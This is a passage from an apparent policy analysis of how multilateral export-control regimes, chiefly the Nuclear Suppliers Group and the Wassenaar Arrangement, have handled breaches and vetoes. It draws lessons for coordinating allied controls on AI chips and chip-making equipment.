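The first list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. It covers uranium and plutonium, reactors, heavy water, and the plants and equipment for enriching uranium, making fuel and reprocessing spent fuel. Small quantities are exempt, and here too sellers have kept shipments just below the limit. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) recounts that officials in Soviet Ukraine exported heavy water in amounts just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold until Moscow cracked down on them.

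The dual-use list covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also contribute significantly to a weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. But a member that refuses a dual-use sale notifies the others, and they agree not to approve the same sale without first consulting the member that refused.

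Members share a licensing policy for the trigger list as well as the list itself. Under paragraph 4(a) of the guidelines in force in 2001, which appear in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000), suppliers should sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has full-scope safeguards. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel therefore count as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the rule closed most nuclear trade to them without naming them. A member can breach the guidelines by licensing a trigger-list sale to one of them.

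The rule has two exceptions. Paragraph 4(b) allows a sale in exceptional cases when it is "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". Paragraph 4(c) exempts agreements made before the rule or, for a country that joined later, before it joined. Even then, the exported item must be under safeguards.

### Russian fuel for Tarapur

The United States supplied fuel for the two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India, until 1980. Other suppliers followed, beginning with France, and Russia agreed in August 2000 to send more. That December, according to the State Department, the "overwhelming majority" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 39 members expressed strong concerns and regarded the sale as inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia shipped the fuel anyway in February 2001, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports, and said the reactors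 needed it for safe operation.

Almost no other member accepted this use of paragraph 4(b). An operator can shut down a reactor that is running out of fuel, so the exception covers the sale only if "safe operation" means any continued operation. That reading would permit fuel sales to any existing reactor that was itself under safeguards.

Russia had already used the other exception for a much larger sale, of two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. Moscow cited a 1988 Soviet-Indian agreement. The Arms Control Association reported that the two governments had reached an understanding that year but had signed no official agreement, and that no money had changed hands. When the United States asked for a commercial contract that predated the rule, Russia did not produce one, and the sale went ahead.

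Russia faced few consequences. The State Department publicly called the fuel shipment a violation and asked Moscow to cancel the arrangement. The objections may have had some effect, since Russia suspended deliveries in 2004, but it kept its membership and its veto. In 2006 it notified the group that it would again supply Tarapur under the safety exception, and this time few members objected. The exception had not changed since 2001, but in July 2005 the United States had announced that it also wanted nuclear trade with India.

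### The waiver for India

The American plan needed the group's consent because India would not open its military facilities to inspectors. The United States first considered proposing criteria that India would have to meet. It then joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell reactors to India, in demanding an exception for India alone. Hibbs suggests this was because Israel and Pakistan might have met any general criteria and claimed the same treatment.

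The group decides by consensus, so each of the 45 members had a veto. The first meeting, in August 2008, ended without agreement. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, almost half the members proposed amendments, about 50 in all. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted regular reviews of India's compliance, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an automatic end to trade if it tested another bomb.

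Varadarajan (2008), in *Thirty words that saved the day*, covered the second meeting from Vienna for an Indian newspaper. The meeting began badly for the Americans. Two days earlier, a congressional committee had published the administration's answers about its policy on nuclear trade with India, and several delegations asked why the group should accept weaker conditions than the United States had set for itself. India, Russia and France rejected an automatic cut-off.

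The solution came from Germany, which had been urging India for weeks to put its non-proliferation promises in writing. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement that repeated India's voluntary moratorium on testing. Negotiators then cited the statement in the waiver, so that permission to trade was "based on" India's commitments. They added, at the urging of Argentina and Brazil, that this was "without prejudice to national positions". They also required the group to meet if any member thought there was a problem.

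At two in the morning on 6 September, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided. According to a commentary from Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, China reportedly encouraged Austria and Ireland to hold out. American officials lobbied through the night, and all four had agreed to the exemption by the time the meeting resumed at eleven. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes a diplomat saying that many delegates "felt pressured to some extent into a decision by the Americans". New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become void if India conducted a nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements.

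Under the waiver, the members must meet if India tests a bomb, but they can end the trade collectively only by consensus. A single member can therefore keep the group from cutting India off, just as a single member could have kept India out before the waiver. Each government can still stop its own sales.

In 2008 the United States, the group's most influential member, asked for an exception to suit its own strategy. Nobody broke a rule, and the United States faced no penalty. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, later negotiated the outline of a deal for six reactors that may have been worth more than $20 billion. But the American request made it harder for Washington to object when China did something similar.

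### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the group in 2004, it had already sold Pakistan two reactors for the Chashma site. It told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors, but did not mention any new ones. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that more were planned, but that China would not announce them until the American agreement with India was approved. China announced Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 in 2010.

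China defended the sale under paragraph 4(c), saying it had made the agreement in 2003, a year before it joined the group. The group had tried to prevent a repeat of the Kudankulam argument. Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that in 2006 the members agreed unanimously that anyone claiming the 4(c) exception must produce documents, such as a commercial contract, but China produced none.

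The United States formally contested the claim, and Western governments pressed China for more information at the group's meeting in June 2011. Diplomats told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that China showed no sign of reconsidering. A rebuke then could hardly have stopped the project, since Pakistani officials were already describing work on the foundations.

Few members wanted a long dispute. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) summarises a workshop attended by officials from 30 member governments, where some participants thought that halting such a small trade was not worth the effort of negotiating a formal exception for Pakistan. By 2017 the members had stopped actively pursuing the matter at their meetings, and China was building larger reactors near Karachi. The main cost to China was financial. Pakistani officials said that they could not have gone ahead without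 China's extremely generous terms, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation.

China could have vetoed the waiver for India, its rival, and Hibbs finds it somewhat surprising that it did not. China may have expected, correctly, that the group would object less to sales to Pakistan once it had made an exception for India.

### Sales that suppliers refused

These cases alone may understate the rule's effect, because they leave out the sales that never happened. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, as one would expect if members were applying the rule. But the group gives no figures and has an interest in presenting the rule as effective.

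Individual cases are more persuasive. France agreed in 1977 to cancel the export of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, although it had wanted the sale and its policy was to judge such exports case by case. American pressure contributed more to the cancellation than the group, whose guidelines recommended only restraint. Pakistan was by then pursuing enrichment instead, with parts not on the list.

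The common rule better explains a later French refusal. In 2011 the group tightened its guidelines so that only NPT members could buy enrichment and reprocessing technology. This gave the six critics of the Indian waiver much of what they had failed to obtain in 2008, and applied it to all buyers. When India then tried to buy enrichment equipment from France, the French refused and cited the new paragraph. France had helped push the waiver through and hoped to sell India reactors, so it had a commercial reason to agree. India has told other suppliers that it would seek to reverse the 2011 change if it became a member. All 48 current members would have to agree.

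The campaign for the waiver is evidence that the rule had force, because the United States and its partners spent three years on it when they could have sold first and argued afterwards. American law also restrained Washington. But Russia also preferred to have the restriction lifted, even though it had already sold India fuel and reactors under doubtful exceptions.

The breaches were also confined to the less dangerous part of the trade. The fuel and reactors went to countries that already had nuclear weapons, and the Tarapur reactors had been under IAEA safeguards since 1994. Officials from member governments told Hibbs that they expected no member to knowingly approve trigger-list sales to a country seeking the bomb. Rival members agreed on that central aim. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union shared intelligence to stop South Africa's weapons programme. Members disagreed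 about whether to treat India and Pakistan, which already had the bomb, as permanent outcasts.

The group's unanimity requirement protects the 2011 rule but also makes the lists hard to update. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in June 2026 that Russia has been vetoing new items in the group and in two similar arrangements. Enrichment technology changes slowly enough for an old list to remain useful, but a list of AI chips would become outdated sooner because its performance thresholds need regular revision.

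### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer firms make them. Each item on the group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield gives no source for these figures and compares makers of a product with firms at a production step, but the gap is wide enough that some error would not close it. When the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, India found other suppliers, but a country that could not buy EUV machines from the Netherlands would find none. A single breach among chip suppliers would therefore do more damage than Russia's fuel shipments did, because those gave India nothing it had been unable to get before.

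A pact among only a few chip suppliers would also lack a safeguard that the nuclear group acquired by accident, which is having members with no sales at stake. Apart from China, the three governments that resisted the Indian waiver longest were Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. None has a nuclear power plant, so they had no sales to gain from the waiver and could more easily defend the rule. Every member of the chip pact would have firms that profit from an exception. The members could invite a few states without a chip industry, but this would give more governments a veto.

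The evidence on detection is mixed. Reactors are enormous, and the group knew about all the disputed sales before the supplier completed them. Belfield points out that the largest AI data centres are also expensive and visible, so other members would probably notice if a government licensed enough chips to fill one. But smuggled chips, like Pakistan's inverters, are small, have many legitimate uses, and can pass through several traders on the way. The nuclear group had the most trouble with such goods, and learned of some purchases only after they had served their purpose.

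The largest difference between the NSG and a chip agreement is that the NSG can rely on the IAEA to apply the full-scope safeguards it makes a condition of supply. Anyone can check whether a country has a safeguards agreement in force, so Russia and China had to rely on exceptions and could not just claim that their customers qualified. No comparable body inspects data centres. Belfield proposes creating one and making chip imports conditional on its approval, on the model of the NPT. Until it exists, members of a chip agreement would have to judge buyers by vaguer criteria, such as the risk of diversion, and a government that wanted to sell could defend almost any licence as an honest difference of opinion.

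Inspectors also limit the harm after a breach. Almost every other supplier thought Russia should not have sent fuel to Tarapur, but the fuel stayed under IAEA safeguards, and the reactors would eventually need more. An AI chip needs no refuelling, and once a member has sold one in breach of an agreement, the buyer can use it for anything until it wears out.

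## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the national lists that bypass its veto

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has kept a common list of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. AI chips would fit naturally in the list's categories for electronics and computers, but governments have not agreed there on which chips need an export licence, because each new entry needs the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. The United States and its allies have instead written similar entries into their own laws.

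### A common item list with national discretion

All of CoCom's former members belong to the arrangement, along with Russia, Ukraine, South Korea and, since 2017, India. They share an item list and very little else. CoCom's members could block one another's sales, but each Wassenaar member decides alone on every licence. There is no common destination list either. Allen and Goldston, in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, point out that the founding document rules out controls aimed at a single country, since the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

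Wassenaar members tell each other about refusals. If Germany turned down the sale of a listed laser to a firm in Pakistan, it would notify the other members, but they could still let their own firms make the same sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires members to consult the country that refused before approving such a sale.

Several places that matter for AI chips are outside the arrangement, including China, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all of the leading chips. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls anyway, according to Junusova and Reinsch in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The list reaches well beyond the membership, but these governments have no say in what goes on it. Before members list an item, they are supposed to consider whether buyers could get it from countries outside the arrangement, which for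 advanced chips depends mostly on Taiwan.

### How Russia blocks new entries

Even when every member cooperates, the list changes slowly. Members hold one plenary meeting a year, and Junusova and Reinsch write that adding a new technology can take up to three years. BIS replaced its own measure of chip performance after one year. If members had started work on an AI chip entry in October 2022 and taken three years, they could have adopted a measure that BIS had dropped two years earlier.

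Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked additions to the Wassenaar control lists in the fields that matter most to its opponents. These fields include quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a trade journal's report on a European Parliament research briefing.

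Russia has an obvious motive to use its veto, because Western governments are trying to keep such goods from its arms industry. President Zelensky of Ukraine said that in one night of strikes in October 2025, Russia used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. The Wassenaar Arrangement therefore gives a veto to a government from which many other members want to withhold the goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus among rivals, but none of them wants more countries to have the bomb.

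Russia breaks no rule when it votes against a proposal. A country can do as much damage by staying in an agreement and using its membership rights as by joining and later breaking the agreement, which is the case Scher and Thiergart worry about.

The members can still agree on less contentious goods. At their December 2025 plenary they updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. They also revised their advice to companies on internal compliance programmes. None of the changes listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) concerned AI chips or the machines that make them.

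South Korea took over the chair on 1 January 2026. Members usually add items only at the yearly plenary, so the test of its chairmanship will be the meeting planned for December 2026 in Vienna. South Korea has more at stake in chip controls than most members because of its large memory industry, but the chair cannot override a veto.

### The American licence exception of September 2024

On 6 September 2024, BIS introduced a rule that allowed governments to coordinate their lists without a Wassenaar vote. The rule expanded the American list to cover quantum computers, chip-making equipment, equipment for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. American exporters now needed permission to send these items even to close allies.

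BIS then created an exception, granted item by item, that let exporters ship without applying for a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. According to Junusova and Reinsch, eleven countries qualified at first (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), and the exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one.

Suppose an ally had put quantum computers on its national list but not gate-all-around transistor technology. An American firm could send it a quantum computer without a licence but would need one to share the transistor technology. If the ally later listed that technology too, BIS could extend the licence exception to cover it.

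National lists avoid the veto because governments do not have to agree on the whole list at once. Each adopts the entries it accepts, and the United States recognises them. This approach can also include countries outside Wassenaar. BIS could in principle extend the exception to Taiwan, though the first eleven countries it covered included neither Taiwan nor South Korea.

The exception doesn't cover AI chips. They remained under entry 3A090, which has its own licence requirements and exceptions, so an ally could not obtain AI chips without a licence by copying the American chip thresholds.

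The exception probably did not persuade many governments to adopt controls. France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia had all changed their lists earlier in 2024. The Netherlands expanded its list one day after the American rule and Japan two days after, so they must have prepared the changes beforehand. The governments had evidently already agreed on the substance in private, and the exception rewarded them for it.

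The exception is a weak way to hold countries to their word. A government that dropped its controls would lose licence-free access to some American goods, but it could still apply for licences, and its own firms could sell to China. Junusova and Reinsch expect that if partners fail to adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to applying its own rules to foreign firms. The foreign direct product rule is therefore the stronger threat. The exception also leaves licensing policy to each country, because a government qualifies by having a control, regardless of how often it refuses licences.

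### The European Union lists what Russia blocked

Unlike the United States, the European Union had a legal problem with adding items to its common control list independently of the multilateral regimes. The list, Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, had always followed those regimes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, believed it had the authority to add only cyber-surveillance tools on its own, because the member states belong to the regimes and the Commission does not.

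Individual EU member states could add their own controls to the common list, and by 2025 more than half had done so, according to WorldECR. The Commission feared that this would create an "incoherent patchwork". Goods move freely inside the EU, so a trader could buy an item in a country that controlled it, take it to one that did not, and export it from there. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's top trade official, called for "one set of uniform EU controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

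The Commission found a way to do this under the existing regulation. Its January 2024 White Paper had suggested using a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt itself unless the European Parliament or the governments object. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* traces this power to Article 17(1) of the regulation. The legal basis for the new entries was that the EU's members had already accepted them in the regimes, even though a veto had prevented formal adoption. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) accordingly says the changes reflect member states' "decisions and commitments".

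The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. The items that the regimes had not formally agreed on have numbers in the 500s, so lawyers call them the 500 series. They include quantum computers, lithography machines, etching and deposition equipment, masks for EUV lithography, scanning electron microscopes for inspecting chips, and gate-all-around technology.

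The 500 series also includes chips. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers certain integrated circuits, and entry 4A507 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, much like the American pair 3A090 and 4A090. The Commission's summary doesn't give the performance threshold for 3A501.a.16.

Finland had already set its own threshold. Its 2024 export control act requires a licence for integrated circuits, such as graphics and tensor processors, with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. The American threshold is 4,800, so if Finland calculates the figure as BIS does, a chip that scores 5,000 needs a licence under the American list but not the Finnish one. A difference this small would matter mainly for chips designed to fit just under a limit, like Nvidia's H20.

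Finland still had these chips on its national list in July 2026, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). Either the 2025 EU entry was narrower than the Finnish one, or Finland had not yet removed the duplicates. The second explanation is plausible because the Finnish government proposed a bill in November 2026 to remove overlaps with EU law (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Export Control News*, 2026).

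The next EU update was announced in September 2026 and has been in force since 20 November. It added advanced computing chips that contain one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU list therefore now covers at least some AI chips. The update also added more chip-making equipment, such as machines for cleaning single wafers and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium.

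*Check your material master*, by the customs software maker AEB, explains that exporters need a licence to send anything on this list outside the EU. The EU's list is more complete than before, but officials in its 27 member states still make the licensing decisions. Few of the leading AI chips are made in Europe, so these officials will mostly be judging resales, such as when a data centre company wants to ship some of the American servers it bought to a buyer abroad.

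Member states also differ on when unlisted goods need a licence. Under Article 4(3) of the regulation, each may require one when an exporter merely suspects that the goods will end up in a weapons programme or another prohibited use. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Ireland, Austria and Sweden have adopted such a rule, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. An exporter who suspects such a use for a chip just below the EU threshold might therefore have to apply for a licence in Ireland but not in France.

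Article 10 of the regulation can narrow such gaps by letting a member state require a licence for goods on another member's national list. Germany could, for instance, use Finland's list to stop a shipment of graphics processors, even if Germany had no such list of its own. The Commission publishes the national lists for this purpose. Its July 2026 compilation included those of Finland, Spain and the Netherlands, but of these three, only Finland's covered AI chips. The Dutch list covers equipment and related software and technology, and Spain's covers equipment and quantum computers. Using Article 10 is optional, though, so a member that wants the sale can choose not to require a licence.

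### The British and Japanese lists

Britain could act independently of the EU, and in March 2024 it introduced national controls on quantum computers, semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing. After the EU created its 500 series, Britain moved to similar entries, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

A further British update was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) separates changes agreed in the multilateral regimes from additional controls on "semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing technologies and specialised materials". It attributes the additional controls to Britain's "wider international commitments", without naming the other parties. "Advanced computing technologies" probably includes AI chips, given how closely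 Britain has followed the EU, but the notice is not explicit about this.

Japan is the clearest case of a country that has matched its allies' controls on equipment and related technology, apparently without listing AI chips. It began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in 2023, and in September 2024 it added controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes. Junusova and Reinsch do not mention AI processors among the additions. Japan's participation matters most for equipment controls because it is more important to the chip industry as a supplier of machines than of finished AI chips.

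These lists are more closely aligned than anything the Wassenaar members could adopt together, but no common text obliges the governments to keep them aligned. Britain, Japan and the EU each revise their lists on their own schedule. When BIS next changes its chip thresholds, each ally will have to decide separately whether to follow, and a government that does nothing will not have broken any publicly known agreement.

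### What allies can control under their own law

In early 2025, Allen and Goldston compared the legal powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States. They found that all of these allies can put AI chips and chip-making equipment on a national list without a Wassenaar decision. The Netherlands did so for equipment in 2023 under a clause of the EU regulation that allows national controls for public security, and Japan did so under a 1949 trade law.

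Apart from lists of controlled goods, the allies had far fewer export-control tools than the United States. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. EU countries had no equivalent and could single out a company only through sanctions law. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could restrict particular buyers, but on narrower grounds than the United States, and Allen and Goldston knew of no ally that had publicly done so to Chinese AI or chip firms. If a Chinese company bought chips just below the performance threshold, the United States could add it to the Entity List, while an EU government would have to change the threshold or impose sanctions.

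American law can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of how the buyer will use it, for example to make advanced chips in China. Most allies, with the possible exception of the EU, could do this only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Their controls on services had the same limit. An American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no American goods are involved, because BIS decided in 2022 that such help could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. No ally had interpreted its own law that way, though South Korea and Taiwan restrict some technology transfers and work for Chinese chipmakers under other laws.

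No ally had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. Allen and Goldston illustrate the consequence with a dispute between Japan and South Korea. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in chip production. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no rule for goods made abroad with Japanese technology. Evading a control on AI chips this way would be much harder, since a leading-edge chip factory takes years to build and depends on machines from several countries. Firms could move design work or server assembly more easily.

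China has been catching up on export controls faster than the allies have. Since 2020 it has passed at least five laws on economic security, and its export controls can now target a particular country and cover goods made abroad.

The Dutch and Japanese governments both imposed controls in 2023 on items that Wassenaar does not control, and the Dutch list of equipment was still in force in July 2026. Benson and Linafelter wrote in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* in spring 2026 that the two governments cannot do this, which is wrong if taken literally. Their more defensible point is that binding either country to a new multilateral framework would take slow and unpopular legislation, and that neither government wants to bear the commercial cost alone. Allen and Goldston reach a similar conclusion. They argue that because the allies already have the power to list AI chips, missing legal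 authority alone cannot explain a failure to follow the United States. Political will and enforcement capacity also matter.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

Some officials and companies want to replace these national lists with a formal body of all Wassenaar members except Russia. American and EU officials discussed the idea in January 2024 under the name "Wassenaar minus one". The new body's members could adopt the blocked entries together, revise them at regular meetings and exchange information about refusals without giving it to Moscow.

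Much of the support comes from industry. A company that exports from several countries has to check each national list, which is hardest for smaller firms. Finland's main employers' association complained that the deadlock had led to more unilateral decisions that do not match, even within the EU. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies in Germany and the rest of Europe, wanted governments to implement the proposals discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations favoured a separate EU regime.

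According to Junusova and Reinsch, the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating or using one would require the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Trying to expel Russia might also drive out other members and leave what they call a "minus several" framework.

The other members could leave and found a new body, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, so the arrangement's collapse would create legal problems well beyond chips. European governments were also wary of a new coalition that looked like an alliance against China, with which they trade heavily. SIPRI warns that widespread use of controls against particular states could undermine the legitimacy of the existing regimes, which comes from rules that apply to every destination. This concern applies more to the American rules on China than to the 500 series, which requires a licence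 for exports to any country outside the EU.

A body without Russia, or "Wassenaar minus one", would still have 41 members, each with a veto if it kept the consensus rule. India and Turkey, for example, may not share the US view of which chips China should have. The members could switch to majority voting, but some governments would then have to enforce controls they had voted against, which no existing regime requires. Junusova and Reinsch report that some experts therefore prefer a much smaller group modeled on the G7, with South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands as members. Any agreement on AI chips needs Taiwan, but Taiwan would be outside both groups unless their members decided to include it.

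The EU has an added difficulty because its member states issue the licences. Even if the Commission promised Washington a common item list, it could not guarantee that Dutch or German officials would refuse a particular sale. Benson and Linafelter note that the EU has no equivalent of BIS with the power to enforce a common policy. A single member state could therefore face Chinese retaliation for a decision that benefits the whole group.

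The United States has also lost much of its ability to negotiate. By the spring of 2026, according to Benson and Linafelter, BIS had restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments. Many employees had left, including long-serving experts who had negotiated earlier agreements. An item list for AI chips depends on such people more than most lists do, because they have to agree on details such as whether to count sparse operations, and must do so again each time the chips improve.

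## Informal pacts among chip-supplying states, 2023 to 2026

Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chip-making equipment in 2023 under a private agreement with the United States. Officials of the three governments reached the agreement in Washington on 27 January and have never published its terms. Both allies had new rules in force by September, whereas adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take three years. Outsiders can compare the three national lists, but they do not know what each government promised, so they cannot reliably tell a breach from a permitted sale.

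### The equipment bargain of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States had stopped American firms from equipping advanced chip factories in China without a licence. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still take some of the orders that Applied Materials and Lam Research had to turn down. Washington had almost no leverage over lithography through its own manufacturers, because no American firm makes competing lithography machines.

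The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, were already on the Wassenaar list, and ASML has never delivered one to a Chinese customer. The talks therefore concerned the previous generation, immersion lithography, which projects ultraviolet light through a film of water. An immersion machine cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, but a factory can split a pattern across several exposures if the machine lines each one up precisely with the last. This accuracy, called overlay, largely determines how advanced a chip the machine can make, and the Dutch and American governments both used it as a threshold for export controls.

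The three sets of rules differ in almost every respect:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022, with a longer equipment list from November 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Machines | Many types, plus any item under American jurisdiction that is bound for an advanced Chinese factory | Newer immersion lithography, some deposition machines, and the films that protect EUV masks | 23 types: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for annealing, 1 for inspection |
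| Destinations | China at first, then also Macau and the other D:5 countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler licences for 42 countries and territories |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | Case by case |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced factories in China | Controls on related software and technology, but not on service work as such | Controls on related technology, but not on service work as such |

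Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China. Japan's trade minister said the government had no particular country in mind, and the Dutch trade minister's March 2023 letter to parliament mentioned neither China nor ASML. ASML formally needs the same Dutch licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan as to Shanghai, so the two shipments differ only in what Dutch officials decide. Those decisions are the most important part of the bargain and the hardest for outsiders to observe, because the officials do not publish them.

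The Dutch government has at times gone further than its published rules required. ASML disclosed on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of its immersion lithography models, which affected a small number of customers in China. Benson and Linafelter of CSIS describe the Dutch and Japanese measures as significant and often discreet. They say the measures were partly a response to American pressure and were designed to minimise Chinese retaliation.

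### Why sales to China rose

The bargain failed if its aim was to reduce the total value of equipment sold to China. ASML's revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 (14 per cent of its total) to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024 (36 per cent). Tokyo Electron earned about a quarter of its revenue in China in the year to March 2023 and more than 40 per cent the following year. American firms' sales to China grew similarly, and the Chinese share of Lam Research's revenue rose from 26 per cent in the year to June 2023 to 42 per cent in the year to June 2024.

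China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's sales of new systems in the third quarter of 2023, compared with 8 per cent in the first. Some of the increase came from the delay between the agreement and its enforcement. Chinese chipmakers learned that controls were coming in January 2023, more than seven months before the Dutch rules took effect, and ASML could still use existing licences to ship many of the newly listed machines until the end of the year. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill sooner because customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries. Most of the machines sold to China were for older kinds of chip, which the three governments had not tried to stop China from making.

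The gaps between the lists mattered more for advanced chips. The Dutch threshold of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, meaning ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. It did not cover the slightly older NXT:1980i, although a skilled factory can make quite advanced chips with such machines. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose processor the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made in a 7-nanometre process without EUV.

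The United States closed this gap through its own law. A rule from October 2023 covers foreign immersion lithography machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, regardless of American content, unless the exporting country also lists them. The Netherlands added these machines to its list in September 2024, and ASML now applies for a licence in The Hague instead of Washington. This is good evidence that American pressure can get a partner to align its item list with the American one. The Dutch government regained control over its own exporter, and ASML said it expected no effect on its financial outlook.

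A larger gap concerns customers and uses. A Chinese company building a line for advanced logic chips might want an etching machine that is on no country's item list. American rules cover anything the factory would use to make advanced chips, so Lam Research would need a licence to supply one, and BIS would presume denial. Tokyo Electron could sell a comparable machine without a Japanese licence. Identical item lists would not prevent this sale, because the American rule depends on what the factory makes and the Japanese rule on what the machine can do.

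In 2025, the House of Representatives' select committee on China found that five leading toolmakers from the three countries had sold China about $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It also found that differences between the countries' rules had let foreign firms sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. The sales total combines machines for advanced chips with the much larger trade in machines for ordinary ones, so it is better evidence of lost American business than of Chinese progress.

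Other evidence suggests that the controls on lithography have had an effect. Benson and Linafelter report that Chinese lithography makers meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but it gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import lithography machines for their Chinese plants.

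### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment, which let it require an American licence for nearly any modern machine sold to China, wherever it was built. BIS exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, reasoning that they had similar controls or would adopt them. Equipment shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel remained covered.

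The new rule let BIS remove an exempt country from the list of 33 if it dropped its controls. If the Netherlands did so, ASML would again need American permission for its sales to China. This threat gave allies a stronger incentive to keep their controls than the licence exception of September 2024, which only made it easier for them to buy certain American goods. The rule also avoided a repeat of the 1982 pipeline quarrel, because it left licensing to the allied governments as long as they cooperated.

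The exemption does less to encourage further alignment because it applies to a whole country, whether or not the lists match. In the example above, Japan kept the exemption for the unlisted etching machine. Once a government had adopted enough controls to qualify, adding another brought no further benefit from the exemption, and its firms would lose sales.

BIS can also withdraw the exemption on its own, even from a country that has kept its commitments. The Netherlands and Japan therefore rely on an American regulation, though they might have preferred an agreement. Both have still kept their commitments. Japan expanded its control list in September 2024, and the Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its own in April 2025. The EU has since added many types of chip-making equipment to its common list, so the Dutch government could no longer remove all of these controls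 alone.

### Who bears the cost

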